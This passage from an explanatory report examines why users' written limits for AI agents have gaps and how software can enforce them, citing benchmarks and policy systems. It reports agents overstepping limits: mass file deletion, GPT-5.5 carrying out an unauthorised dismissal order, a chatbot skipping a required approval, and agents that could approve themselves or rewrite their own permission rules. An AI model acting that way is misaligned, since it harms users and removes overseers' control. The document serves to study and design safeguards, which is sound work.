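Agents keep to a limit far more often when the user states it in the request. But a user can't list every limit, and the longer the list gets, the more likely the agent is to break something on it.

### Why every list has gaps

Economists and lawyers have long studied a similar problem with contracts. Someone hiring a worker would ideally use a complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that fixes the worker's reward for every action in every situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why people usually can't write one. They can't foresee every situation, and working out terms for the ones they do foresee may not be worth the effort. Some conditions are too hard to describe unambiguously or to verify afterwards. People also leave some gaps on purpose because they expect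 to know more later.

Even a contract that looks complete can have gaps. For example, an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane wipes out the crop or the peas arrive rotten. The parties presumably didn't intend to require delivery after the hurricane or payment for rotten peas.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wrote about reward functions, the scores developers use to train some AI systems, but the same reasons apply to a user's prohibitions. Someone who writes "don't spend more than £50" may not think of a free trial that starts charging next month, and may not bother to add an exception for urgent medicine.

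Contracts work despite their gaps because they contain implied terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a robot and a human worker who are both rewarded only for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase appears in the way, the robot knocks it over, because its reward doesn't cover vases. The human's contract doesn't cover vases either, but she walks around it because she knows that if she broke it, she might have to pay for it, lose future work or feel ashamed.

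### What can happen to the things a user leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out mathematically what happens when an agent has no implied terms. In their model, a person cares about *L* features of the world and always prefers more of each, but the agent's objective includes only *J* of them, where *J* is smaller than *L*. Resources are limited, so getting more of one feature eventually means having less of another. The agent keeps improving its objective for as long as it can.

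Their first theorem is that if the agent's changes settle into a final state, every unmentioned feature ends up at its lowest possible value. The proof is that if an unmentioned feature were still above its minimum, the agent could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a mentioned one, so the state would not be final.

Suppose a user gives an agent £300 for a weekend away and asks for the best travel and hotel it can get, but forgets to mention food. Travel, hotel and food are each worth the square root of the amount spent on them, so each extra pound adds less value than the one before. The agent starts from the split the user chose last time.

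| Stage | Travel | Hotel | Food | Value of travel and hotel | Value of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last time's split | £60 | £60 | £180 | 15.5 | 28.9 |
| Partway | £100 | £100 | £100 | 20.0 | 30.0 |
| Agent's final plan | £150 | £150 | £0 | 24.5 | 24.5 |

The agent's objective improves throughout. The user benefits at first, because the old split put too much into food, but ends up worse off than under that split. A prohibition can limit the damage. If the user adds "don't cut food below £50", the agent ends with £125, £125 and £50, a split worth 29.4. But this depends on the user remembering to protect food, and if travel insurance also matters, the agent will take the money from the insurance instead.

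In this example the loss is limited, because spending on food can't fall below zero. The second theorem covers cases in which an unmentioned feature can get much worse. It assumes that for any level of utility, the set of achievable states that are at least that good is compact (closed and bounded). Roughly, changing the world too far in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. Under this assumption, whichever features the person mentions, their utility ends up below any given level if an unmentioned feature can fall far enough.

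Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analyse two remedies. One is for the agent to leave every unmentioned feature as it is. This prevents the harm, but it can also prevent the benefit. In the example, food would stay at £180 and the agent could not improve on the even split of the remaining £120. The other is for the person to update the objective regularly. This works if the agent doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. An agent that deletes 48,000 files in 103 seconds is too fast for that.

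Agents built on language models don't fit the theorem's assumptions very well. They normally stop when the job seems done, whereas the agent in the theorem never stops optimising. They have also learned from human writing about preferences that users leave unstated, such as that people on holiday want to eat. The assumption about limited resources fits money and storage space, but an agent can usually leave somebody's private messages unread without much effect on the task. So the theorem shows only that omissions are dangerous when an agent pursues its stated goal hard and ignores everything else. How far real agents do this is an empirical question.

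### Do capable agents fill the gaps sensibly?

One reply to the theorem is that a capable agent will walk around the vase. Some evidence for this comes from *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), a test by the researcher who led the study of delegation regret. Ten models read 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and a proposed action. In each scenario, the model could act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. The scenarios included 48 pairs designed to differ in only one feature.

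In some pairs, the user asked for the action in one version and for something narrower in the other, such as reviewing the calendar instead of changing it. The models chose to act 78 to 100 percentage points less often in the narrower version. The three human annotators' votes for acting fell less, from 81% to 53%. The models also chose to act 17 to 63 points less often when the action was irreversible, such as deleting a picture permanently instead of moving it to the Trash. Some of these pairs also differed in other ways, so the effect of irreversibility is less certain.

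However, whether other people would see the result hardly affected the models' responses, though it had seemed to matter to the students in the earlier study. All ten models also asked the user less often when they carried out the tasks with tools than when they judged a proposed action. One model's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. In the tool test, the models didn't see the proposed action and could choose a different one, which may explain some of the drop. A model may also be able to identify what people expect but not apply it while carrying out a task.

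*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 simulated iPhone tasks with requirements that the user had not stated. For example, a request to delete old documents to free up space implicitly excludes current projects and files with no backup. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met all the requirements in 48.3% of the tasks. More capable models did not reliably do better. GPT-5 scored 44.9%, while its successor GPT-5.1 scored 20.5%.

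These numbers make agents look worse than they would in everyday use, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only tasks that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed, and the agents could not ask questions. Newer models may also do better. Still, the agents could have discovered the requirements by looking around, and one common failure was acting without looking. Zhang and colleagues' finding that newer agents overreached in about a fifth of runs also suggests that users can't rely on them to fill every gap.

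An agent with better common sense would still need a list. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that the right treatment of the vase depends on the circumstances. If the boxes contain medical equipment for trauma patients, the vase doesn't matter, unless it is sacred to the people who need the treatment. An agent that knows what most households want may still not know that a child in a particular household is allergic to nuts.

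### Banning an action does not ban its result

A prohibition usually names an action, but the user usually wants to avoid a result, and most results can come about in several ways. "Don't email my boss" leaves the agent free to send a calendar invitation, comment on a shared document or ask a colleague to pass on the message. An agent that has a message to deliver and can't use email may try another channel just to finish the job, without looking for a loophole. More general tools leave more routes open, and an agent that can run commands on a computer can do most of what its owner can do there.

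The user could instead prohibit an outcome, as in "don't let my boss find out". This rule covers every way the boss could find out, but the agent has to predict consequences, such as whether a colleague will repeat something. The rule is also hard for software to check, like the earlier one against sending anything embarrassing.

People who test agents also have trouble listing everything an agent must not do. Zhang and colleagues could list the forbidden actions in AuthorizationBench because they took them from real cases. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of office work, checks the final result instead of listing every unwanted change. In one task, the agent had to add three interviews to a calendar of 283 events. The researchers checked that the calendar ended with exactly 286 events and that the mailbox still held its original seven messages. These checks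 catch extra events and messages that nobody thought to forbid, but they require knowing in advance what the finished job should look like.

### Deny-lists and allow-lists

A deny-list forbids only what it names, while an allow-list permits only what it names. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) recommended basing access on permission instead of exclusion, a principle it called fail-safe defaults, because the designers of a large system will inevitably overlook some things. With file permissions, for example, people soon notice an oversight that blocks them, but may never notice one that leaves a file unprotected.

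Suppose a family asks an agent to order the weekly groceries. Their deny-list is "don't spend more than £80, don't buy alcohol and don't change the delivery address". Their allow-list is "buy only things we have ordered before, up to £80, for delivery to our home on Saturday". The results below assume the agent follows each list exactly.

| What happens | With the deny-list | With the allow-list |
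|---|---|---|
| The shop offers a free trial of a paid delivery plan | The agent may sign up | The agent declines |
| The usual bread has sold out | The agent can buy another loaf | The family gets no bread unless they have ordered another kind before |
| A new cereal is on offer and contains nuts | The agent may buy it | The agent leaves it |
| The family needs a birthday cake for the first time | The agent can buy one | Somebody has to change the list |
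| A familiar item has doubled in price | The agent may buy it | The agent may buy it |

In this example, the allow-list prevents the worst outcomes but leaves the family without bread and with more work. The family can see these problems and correct the list as they go, whereas they may not notice the delivery plan until it starts charging them. The last row shows that an allow-list can also have gaps. Every permission covers cases the user hasn't considered, and a broad one such as "use the computer to do the shopping" would permit almost as much as no list.

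An allow-list suits a repetitive job much better than an open-ended request such as "help me plan my move," where the user can't predict which companies the agent will need to contact or which documents it will need to read. For open-ended work, users may have to accept a deny-list's gaps or give the agent a broader instruction.

### One broad instruction instead of a list

Legal writers distinguish rules, which settle in advance what is forbidden, from standards, which leave some of that to be decided when a case arises. "Don't drive above 30 miles per hour" is a rule and "drive with reasonable care" is a standard. "Don't delete any messages" is close to a rule, while "ask before doing anything irreversible" is closer to a standard.

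Rules still need judgement in borderline cases. In a 1958 essay, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example of a rule against taking a vehicle into a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. A user who writes "don't share my files" has the same difficulty. Emailing a file to a stranger obviously breaks the rule, but printing it at a copy shop or uploading it to a translation website may not.

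The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that rules take more work to write, because someone has to decide their content beforehand, while standards take more work to apply, because someone has to decide what they require in each case. Rules are therefore worth writing for situations that occur often and in similar forms, and standards suit varied situations that are individually rare. By this reasoning, a user should write a specific rule for newsletters that arrive every day and a broad instruction for unexpected situations.

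A court decides what a legal standard, in Kaplow's sense, finally means after somebody has acted, but an agent has to interpret a user's standard before acting, often with nobody checking. If it wrongly decides that a deletion is reversible, a later correction won't bring the files back.

Pochampally's results suggest that models interpret written rules more consistently than open questions of permission. When a written policy settled the decision, three models applied it with 97.3% to 100% accuracy, averaged so that each type of correct answer counted equally. Without such a policy, the models differed widely in when they acted. When most of the annotators would not have acted, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite acted 20% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 55%. The three annotators also disagreed with one another, giving the same answer in only 79 of the 156 scenarios.

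None of this directly tests the instruction "ask before doing anything irreversible". It is more specific than having no policy, so models may well apply it more consistently, and it covers actions the user never imagined. But it wouldn't stop an agent from reading someone's bank transactions, which changes nothing but which many users would want to forbid. Combining a few specific prohibitions with one broad instruction seems better than using either alone.

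### What happens as the list gets longer

Even if a user could list everything, the agent would have to follow the whole list. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (2025), Jaroslawicz and colleagues asked 20 models to write a business report that included up to 500 specified words, each counting as one instruction. With 500 words, the best models included only 68% of them. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026), a review of this research, reports that some models were nearly perfect up to a certain number of instructions and then declined quickly, while others declined from the start.

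Newer models do better. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions in one year* describes a 2026 repeat of the test in which several models included all 500 words. With 5,000 words, GPT-5.5 still included about 99%. Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI systems, presents this as good news for people who write long instruction files. But the test contains only instructions to include words, not prohibitions.

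The percentage of instructions followed can also be misleading, because a user usually needs every prohibition to hold. If an agent obeys each rule 98% of the time and failures are independent, the chance that it obeys all of them is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 67% for 20 rules, and 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36% for 50 rules.

To obey all 50 in 95% of runs, it would have to obey each one about 99.9% of the time.

Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, measured how often models followed every rule they were given. Five models wrote short essays under 10 to 160 rules, including a word-count range, an exact number of paragraphs, and words to use or avoid.

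| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

Sonnet seems to obey each rule less reliably as more are added. Its score with 10 rules corresponds to obeying each one about 99.4% of the time. At that rate it would score 77% with 40 rules, but it scored 24%. Some of this drop may be specific to the task, since fitting more required words into an essay of limited length leaves less room for everything else.

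### Why failures come in clusters

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested the assumption that a model's failures on different rules are independent. Across 15 models given up to 12 rules at once, failures were nearly independent, with an average correlation of 0.067 between pairs of rules. The main exceptions were rules that depended on the same feature of the text. For example, a model that wrote the wrong number of sentences broke every rule that relied on that number.

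Agents' failures probably share more causes than this, because one decision can lead to many actions. In one *HANDBOOK.md* task, the company's handbook allows only two named people to authorise a dismissal, but a vice-president who is not one of them emails an order to dismiss an employee. GPT-5.5 obeyed the email in every run that Panavas and colleagues examined. In one run it searched for authorisation from the two named people, found none and went ahead anyway. Its single decision to treat the order as valid led it to revoke the employee's access, request their final pay and announce the departure to colleagues.

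An agent can also lose a whole list at once, as Summer Yue's agent might have done with a longer set of rules in the chat. Suppose this happens in 2% of runs and the agent obeys every rule in the rest. Each rule still holds 98% of the time, but all 50 hold together in 98% of runs instead of 36%. The user has far fewer bad runs, but can't rely on any of the rules in a bad run. Conflicting rules make it less likely that all the rules hold together, because obeying one means breaking another.

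The overall results of *HANDBOOK.md* also suggest that failures cluster. Panavas and colleagues gave agents 65 tasks governed by handbooks of 20 to 124 pages and graded each task on about 13 criteria. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion in only 36.2% of runs, compared with 21.9% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 21.5% for GPT-5.5. If 13 equally difficult criteria failed independently, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 would each have missed at most one criterion in about 57% of runs. They did so in about 46% and 32%, respectively, so failures were more concentrated than independence predicts. Differences in difficulty between tasks would also produce this pattern.

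These scores are weak evidence about prohibitions alone, because only 28% of the criteria checked for forbidden outcomes. Agents did much better in *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test using customer-management software, where they passed every check for forbidden actions and protected data in 91.2% of the 2,640 runs that had such checks. Most failures on those tasks occurred because the agent had not done required work correctly. In Vasileva's tests, a ban on using a particular word was among the rules least affected by adding others. With eight or more rules, models obeyed it about 89% as often as when it was the only rule.

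Repeating the list may also help more than Gamage's study could show. Kutomanov describes a 2024 test in which models had to follow up to six requirements that accumulated over a conversation. Repeating them all at the end raised the share the models met by an average of 22.3 percentage points. The models are now old and the requirements concerned the form of their answers, so the benefit for a current agent's actions could be quite different.

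For most users, missing rules are a bigger problem than long lists, because few people will write 40 prohibitions for an assistant. With ten rules, Claude Sonnet 5 broke at least one in about 6% of essays, which is tolerable for essays but not for payments. It therefore makes sense to leave out rules unrelated to the current job and use the space for limits the agent couldn't guess, such as a child's allergy or a person it must never contact.

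## Can a plain-language rule be turned into one that software enforces?

An agent can lose a rule, break it to finish a job, or overlook it in a long list. These failures do no harm if software outside the model checks each tool call and blocks the forbidden ones. But the software needs an exact definition of which calls to block, and an ordinary sentence rarely provides one. Current systems can translate a rule into such a definition fairly well when it concerns data that tools record, such as amounts, recipients and times. Rules that depend on meaning are harder to translate, and researchers have hardly tested translation on rules written by people without technical training.

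### From a sentence to a blocked email

To enforce the rule "never share my medical information with anyone except my doctor", software has to work out whether a tool call shares information, whether that information is medical, and whether the recipient is the doctor.

Email and chat tools obviously share information, but so do calendar invitations, online forms, comments in shared documents, and search engines if the agent types the user's symptoms into them. Taken literally, the rule may stop the agent from reading the records, because an agent that runs in the cloud sends what it reads to the company that operates it. Only one of the 21 research systems that Michael and Roesner surveyed in *How Agents Ask for Permission* took account of users who want to keep data from that company.

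Medical information is easy to recognise in a folder of test results, but it also turns up in pharmacy receipts, calendar entries and emails about other things. One approach is for software to mark everything in the health folder as private and refuse to pass it to any tool marked as public. To catch a diagnosis that the agent has reworded, the software has to treat everything the agent writes after opening the folder as private, which may block a grocery order. Another approach is to have a model inspect each outgoing message. This allows the grocery order but can miss a reworded diagnosis.

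The user also has to specify who "my doctor" is, in practice by giving one or more addresses. Some cases depend on what the user wants and can't be decided from dictionary definitions.

| Case | If the rule forbids it | If the rule permits it |
|---|---|---|
| The pharmacy asks what other medicines the user takes | The prescription has to wait | The pharmacy learns about unrelated conditions |
| The insurer asks for a diagnosis before paying a claim | The user has to handle the claim | The insurer keeps a record of the diagnosis |
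| The agent tells the user's manager about a hospital appointment | The agent has to leave the absence unexplained | The manager learns that the user may be ill |

A translator that doesn't ask about these cases has to guess. Suppose the user rules out all three. A simplified structured rule might then be:

> Forbid any call that sends text or files outside the user's own accounts,
> when the content includes health information,
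> unless every recipient is on the list "Dr Patel's surgery".

Now suppose the agent tries to email Dr Patel, with a copy to the user's sister, and the message includes "the scan was clear". The software finds the email tool on its list of tools that send things. A classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) rates the message as probably containing health information. The sister's address isn't on the list of allowed recipients, so the software blocks the call. If the translator had written "unless a recipient is on the list" instead of "unless every recipient is on the list", the sister would have received the message.

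Apart from the classifier, each step is a simple comparison that gives the same result every time. If the classifier rates "the scan was clear" as harmless, the message goes out, even though the software has applied the rule exactly as written. Commercial systems work the same way. *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, gives the example of a bank that wants to reject any dispute form containing a Social Security number. The translated rule calls a classifier and blocks the form if the classifier's confidence is at least 0.2. The bank's sentence gave no threshold, so the translation service used its default. Social Security numbers at least have a fixed format, which health information lacks.

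### Where the model's judgement comes in

A system can apply a user's sentence in three main ways: a model can judge every action against the sentence, a model can translate the sentence once into a policy language, or the user can choose from fixed options.

A model that judges each action can work with any sentence and might handle the pharmacy sensibly without an explicit exception. But it may judge similar actions differently, and the user can't see its decisions in advance. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang et al., 2025) tested such a judge, DynaGuard, on simulated customer-service jobs for a shop and an airline. With three open models as agents, DynaGuard raised the average share of jobs that followed the company's policies from 38% to 74%. Formal rules that the researchers wrote for another system, AgentSpec, raised it to 82%. DynaGuard also hindered useful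 work. With the largest model, the share of ordinary shop jobs completed within the rules fell from 26% to 10%. DynaGuard is a small model, and a leading model would probably judge better.

When a model translates a plain-language rule in advance, ordinary software can apply it to each later decision. A mistake in the translation affects every case the rule covers, but somebody has a chance to find it before the agent starts. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) lists the usual mistakes: models invent people or resources, leave out conditions, and write rules that are formally valid but differ in meaning from the original.

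Fixed options avoid the need to translate the user's sentence, but they can't express most of what the sentence said. On the four-category menu in Yan's study, choosing "never" for private information would also keep the records from the doctor, and choosing "ask" would postpone every decision. A model may still have to decide which tools belong in which category.

### Two systems in detail

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes a permission system in which the agent can use a protected resource only if a permission covers it. Each permission pairs a resource with an action, such as reading. Resources form trees, such as a calendar that divides into years, months and days. A user can type "Grant access to calendar for July 2026 to see my schedule", and a model turns this into permission to read `Year(2026)::Month(July)`. The user can review and edit the permission before it takes effect.

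When the agent calls a calendar tool, code supplied by the calendar application works out which permissions the call needs. AC4A subtracts the permissions the user has granted and runs the call only if none remain. For example, if the agent requests events from 20 July to 10 August and the user has granted access to the July dates but not the August ones, AC4A refuses the call.

AC4A depends on the application's code to report correctly what each call needs. In Sharma and Grossman's example, a call reads events from January to mid-February but the application reports that it needs only January, so AC4A would let it run. AC4A's permissions cover resources and actions, so they can't easily limit what a message contains. A user could withhold the medical records or let the agent write only to certain people, but it would be hard to let the agent email the sister about lunch while forbidding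 it to mention the scan.

AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a service for companies' security, compliance and operations teams, who can write rules in English and have them converted to Cedar, AWS's policy language. A gateway between the agent and its tools checks each call and allows it only if a "permit" rule covers it and no "forbid" rule does.

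One of AWS's examples allows refunds only during business hours and only up to $2,500, and the service turns it into a permit rule. If somebody later adds a broader permit rule for refunds, those limits no longer hold, because one matching permit rule is enough to allow a refund. A forbid rule would still apply, so "never" should become a forbid rule. The medical rule would also need a permit rule before the doctor could receive anything.

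In the summer of 2026, AWS added Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can take earlier actions into account. To translate a document into Dogwood, the service splits it into single rules, sets aside those that Dogwood can't express, translates the rest, and checks that each result is valid and uses the names of real tools. If the check fails, the service tries again with the error messages.

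Setting aside rules that can't be translated is an important safeguard, because a forced translation could pass the validity check but enforce something else. AWS's examples of untranslatable rules include acting in the customer's best financial interest and refusing wire transfers at weekends. The weekend rule fails because Dogwood can't look up the day of the week. Dogwood also can't enforce an instruction to remove a Social Security number from a note, because the gateway can refuse a call but can't edit it. People often want limits like these at home, and a product for them would have to show clearly which of their sentences it wasn't enforcing.

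Other systems let a model write the rules for each job. *Progent* (2025) includes prompts that ask a model to allow only the tool calls a task needs, and to revise the rules if a tool's result seems to require it. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) identifies these revisions as a possible vulnerability and notes that Progent's guarantees are only as good as the rules. AC4A has an even looser mode in which a model grants whatever permission a blocked call needs and the agent tries again. Sharma and Grossman say this mode provides no security beyond a record of what happened. A model that can revise rules or grant permissions in these ways shouldn't be able to change or override a user's prohibitions.

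### What research systems and products offer

Michael and Roesner looked for three qualities in the 21 research systems: little effort for the user, rules with a formal basis, and deterministic enforcement, which means that the same rule applied to the same call always gives the same decision. Twelve systems required little effort, eleven had formal rules, and twelve had deterministic enforcement. They concluded that no system fully achieved all three. However, they list one system, FORGE, under all three, so the conclusion may be slightly too strong, but the combination is clearly rare.

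Six of the 21 let users write rules in plain language, and five took no rules from users, relying on a model to predict what users would want. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. This is a serious omission for standing rules, which can become outdated when, for example, a user changes doctors.

The five commercial agents were better at letting users revise permissions but let them specify less. None had a setting where users could write rules in their own words. The table shows what Michael and Roesner found in May and June 2026, and the products may have changed since.

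| Agent | What the user could set | Limits on changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each permission | The user couldn't stop a model from sometimes giving the approval |
| Claude Cowork | Access to a folder, including deletion | An old session kept its access if the user reopened it |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Approval of each action | The user couldn't approve actions in advance |
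| ChatGPT, agent mode | Nothing for the remote browser | There was no permission to change |
| Codex | User approval, or review by a model | The choice applied to every tool in the session |

Even a fixed option can hide the fact that a model is making the decision. With "Needs approval" selected, the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, and the log recorded that no approval was required. Claude explained that it had inferred permission from the request. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. A draft is fairly harmless, and a user who asks for one has arguably approved it, but the setting appeared to mean that Claude would ask first.

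### "Not before I approve"

Summer Yue's "don't action until I tell you to" is a rule about order, so software can't enforce it by looking at each call in isolation. It needs a record of what has already happened. In linear temporal logic, the notation AutoTap used for household devices, a first attempt for deletions would be:

¬delete U approve

This formula means "no deletion until approval", and it has two problems. The operator U requires approval to come eventually, so the formula is violated if the user never approves anything, even though Yue would have been happy with that outcome. The more dangerous problem is that a single approval satisfies the formula permanently. If the user approves the deletion of one newsletter, the agent can then delete the rest of the inbox.

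A safer rule ties each action to its own approval. AWS's *Temporal policies* gives the example of an agent that can sell shares only if an approval for the same stock and number of shares arrived within the previous hour. For an inbox, each approval would have to identify the message it covers.

Kamath and colleagues built a system called Agent-C to enforce such rules. It records calls and their results, and before each new call it uses a solver, a program that checks logical formulas, to test whether the call would break a rule. If it would, the model has to produce a different one. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the policies in 93% of ordinary shop jobs but in only 24% of those where a simulated customer pushed for something forbidden. With Agent-C, it followed them in 100% of both. That score follows largely from the design, since the software refuses any call that breaks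 a formal rule. A more informative result is that the share of ordinary shop jobs completed within the rules rose from 77% to 80%.

Agent-C records the user's approval through an extra tool that the agent itself calls. An agent could presumably satisfy the formal rule by calling this tool without the user's approval. Approval should therefore come from something the agent can't operate, such as a button in the user's app.

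A model acting as judge has particular difficulty with the order of events. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, asked models whether one event had followed another in artificial logs, with the two events 1 to 1,000 steps apart. Smaller models began to fail at a gap of about ten steps. Leading models coped with this simple rule, but with more complex rules they got worse as the gap grew. They also became less accurate as the number of rules increased.

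In Alamdari and colleagues' system, TRAC, a model identifies what happened at each step and formal software tracks the order. In logs from three simulated environments, TRAC with a small model found violations more accurately than the largest models did alone. The comparison favours TRAC somewhat, because the researchers defined the correct answers by running TRAC with perfect labels. Still, ordinary software can track order easily, so there is little reason to have a model do it.

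Formal rules about order can also fail in ways an ordinary user wouldn't expect. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes an agent with a $5,000 limit that requests three $2,000 transfers at once. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three, because none has completed when the requests arrive. Changing one word makes the rule add up requested transfers instead, which blocks the third. The history that AWS's rules can check also covers only one session and at most 24 hours, so they can't enforce "no more than £200 a month", and a daily limit resets whenever the agent opens a new session.

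### How accurate are the translations?

ConLeash still has the best result for sentences written by study participants, 45 out of 48, but the task descriptions had told those participants what to protect.

Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate a shop's policies into Agent-C's language. Using the translated rules, a small agent followed the policies in every ordinary shop job and completed 42.11% of the jobs, the same results as with the researchers' handwritten rules. The translations differed from the handwritten rules and tended to contain unnecessary checks, but these did no measurable harm. However, the English came from the benchmark's policy document, and few people write an assistant procedures like the ones in it, such as confirming a customer's identity by email address, or by name and postcode, before doing anything else.

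The sentences used to test *AutoCedar* (2026) are even further from ordinary use. A language model wrote the English for its 200 reference cases from formal specifications, so each sentence was based on a complete rule. A user writes out of worry and may say something as vague as "don't touch my photos".

*Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) argues that requiring an exact match with one annotator's rules is too strict a test of correctness, because different rules can express the same sentence. The researchers instead judged whether the rules produced from 714 sentences had the same meaning as the sentences, without knowing which method had produced them. This is a fairer test of translation, but it can't show whether a sentence expressed what its author wanted. A faithful translation of the medical rule would keep the insurer from seeing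 a diagnosis even if the user had forgotten about the claim.

AWS advises its customers to say whether a limit applies to attempts or only to successes, to replace "recently" with a number of minutes, and to specify whether "three transfers per hour" means per customer or per account. This gives an idea of how much precision a translator needs. A compliance team can provide these details, but it would be better for the software to ask other users for them.

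### Which tools does the rule cover?

Even if a ban on deletion is translated well, software can't enforce it without a record of which tools can delete things. Besides running the experiment with 113 participants, Yan built and tested a program that creates such a record. It uses Claude Sonnet 5 to read each tool's name, description and input format, and to label what the tool can do, what sensitive data it handles, and whether it affects anything outside the user's environment. The program stores the labels and applies the user's rules whenever the agent calls a tool.

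Three people labelled 120 tools for comparison. Yan used 20 of these to refine the instructions and tested the program on the other 100. Its action labels matched the human ones exactly for 69.0% of the tools, and it got the main action right for 90.0%. For sensitive data, the category that matters most to the medical rule, agreement was 77.8%. Across all 120 tools, exact agreement was 72.5% for the model and 43.3% for keyword matching.

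Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action. The program missed 14% of the tools that the rule should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of those it should have allowed. Sending uncertain cases to the user lowered the miss rate only to 11%, because the model's confidence was high for most of its mistakes.

These are percentages of tools. If a tool is missed, the rule doesn't apply to any call to it while the stored label lasts. If an agent has three tools that can delete things, and each has an independent 14% chance of being missed, the chance of missing at least one is 36%. Yan deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so the rate for everyday tools may well be lower. But none of the descriptions were intentionally misleading, as a malicious developer's might be. Yan concludes that the program isn't reliable enough to act as a security boundary by itself.

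A more basic problem with the medical rule is that the program labels the tool without looking at individual calls, so an email tool gets the same label whether the agent is writing to the doctor or to a neighbour. Enforcing the exception requires checking the recipient and text of every email.

### Can users check a translated rule?

AWS shows each translated policy beside the sentence it came from and tells customers to compare the two. It warns that its validation can't confirm that a policy means what its author intended. Customers who can't read Dogwood, the language of the translated policies, need another way to check that meaning.

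One way to check the rule is to translate it back into English. AC4A can display the permissions in force as ordinary sentences. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, a model compares each translated-back rule with the original sentence, and a person reviews any that don't seem to match. But a model that translates the rule back may hide a mistake in it. It could describe "unless a recipient is on the list" as "only your doctor can receive medical information", which is what the user wanted but not what the rule does. Software that builds the sentence from fixed templates would avoid this, though some of the English would be clumsy.

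Examples seem more promising. A system could show the user an email to Dr Patel with a copy to the sister, and report that the rule would allow it. A model can generate borderline cases like this, and the software can run the actual rule on them, including its classifier, so the results don't depend on anyone's description of the rule. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announced a similar approach for policies that check a model's answers, in which plain-language tests help customers refine the formal policy.

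Yan suggests previewing typical actions when people set a rule, so they can see which ones would trigger prompts. AWS lets companies run a rule in a trial mode that records its decisions without enforcing them. A trial on real work may show that a rule would have blocked the pharmacy, but the agent is unprotected in the meantime. A week without problems is also weak evidence about rare cases, as Yue found.

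AWS's tools can flag Cedar rules that are too permissive or too restrictive, but they can't do this for Dogwood rules that depend on earlier actions, such as "not before I approve".

Little research has tested whether people without technical training would notice a bad translation. The earlier research on file permissions suggests that showing people what a rule actually permits would help, but that they may still be unable to fix a mistake they can see, as in the Jana task. When an example shows the sister receiving the scan result, the user should be able to mark it as wrong, have the software propose a corrected rule, and see what the new rule does with the same email.

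## Does asking for approval before each action work better than a written rule?

Approval prompts let users judge a specific action instead of writing a rule that anticipates it. If a prompt shows a proposed email to Dr Patel with a copy to the user's sister, the user can reject it without having foreseen that the agent might copy her in or written a rule against it. This safeguard works even if the agent has lost an instruction, because software outside the model blocks the action until the user approves it.

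The protection then depends on the user, who has to see the prompt early enough to prevent harm, read it, and understand what the action will do. People often fail to do this. Even the group in Yan's study that decided on every action individually let about 40% of the overreach through. An agent that decides for itself when to ask may also ask too late, as did most of the agents in AuthorizationBench that both asked and overreached. Software can instead pause every action of a certain kind, but this produces many more prompts.

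### What Android users did

Smartphone users faced the same problem earlier. Before installing an app in 2012, Android users saw a list of the permissions it requested, and they could either accept them all or not install the app. In *Android Permissions: User Attention, Comprehension, and Behavior*, Felt and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 users online and observed 25 in a laboratory. In both studies, 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions while installing an app. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant.

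An installation screen covers everything an app might do later, so it is closer to a standing rule than to an approval prompt. In *Android Permissions Remystified*, Wijesekera and colleagues (2015) studied individual uses of a permission by giving 36 people phones that recorded when apps used protected data, then asking them about particular cases. At least 80% of the participants would have blocked at least one request, and overall they wanted to block more than a third of requests. People evidently had preferences about particular cases that a blanket permission did not reflect. But apps made requests so often that asking about each one would have been impractical. Android later compromised by asking when an app first needed a permission and then remembering the answer, which turns one decision into a standing rule.

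### What the prompt shows

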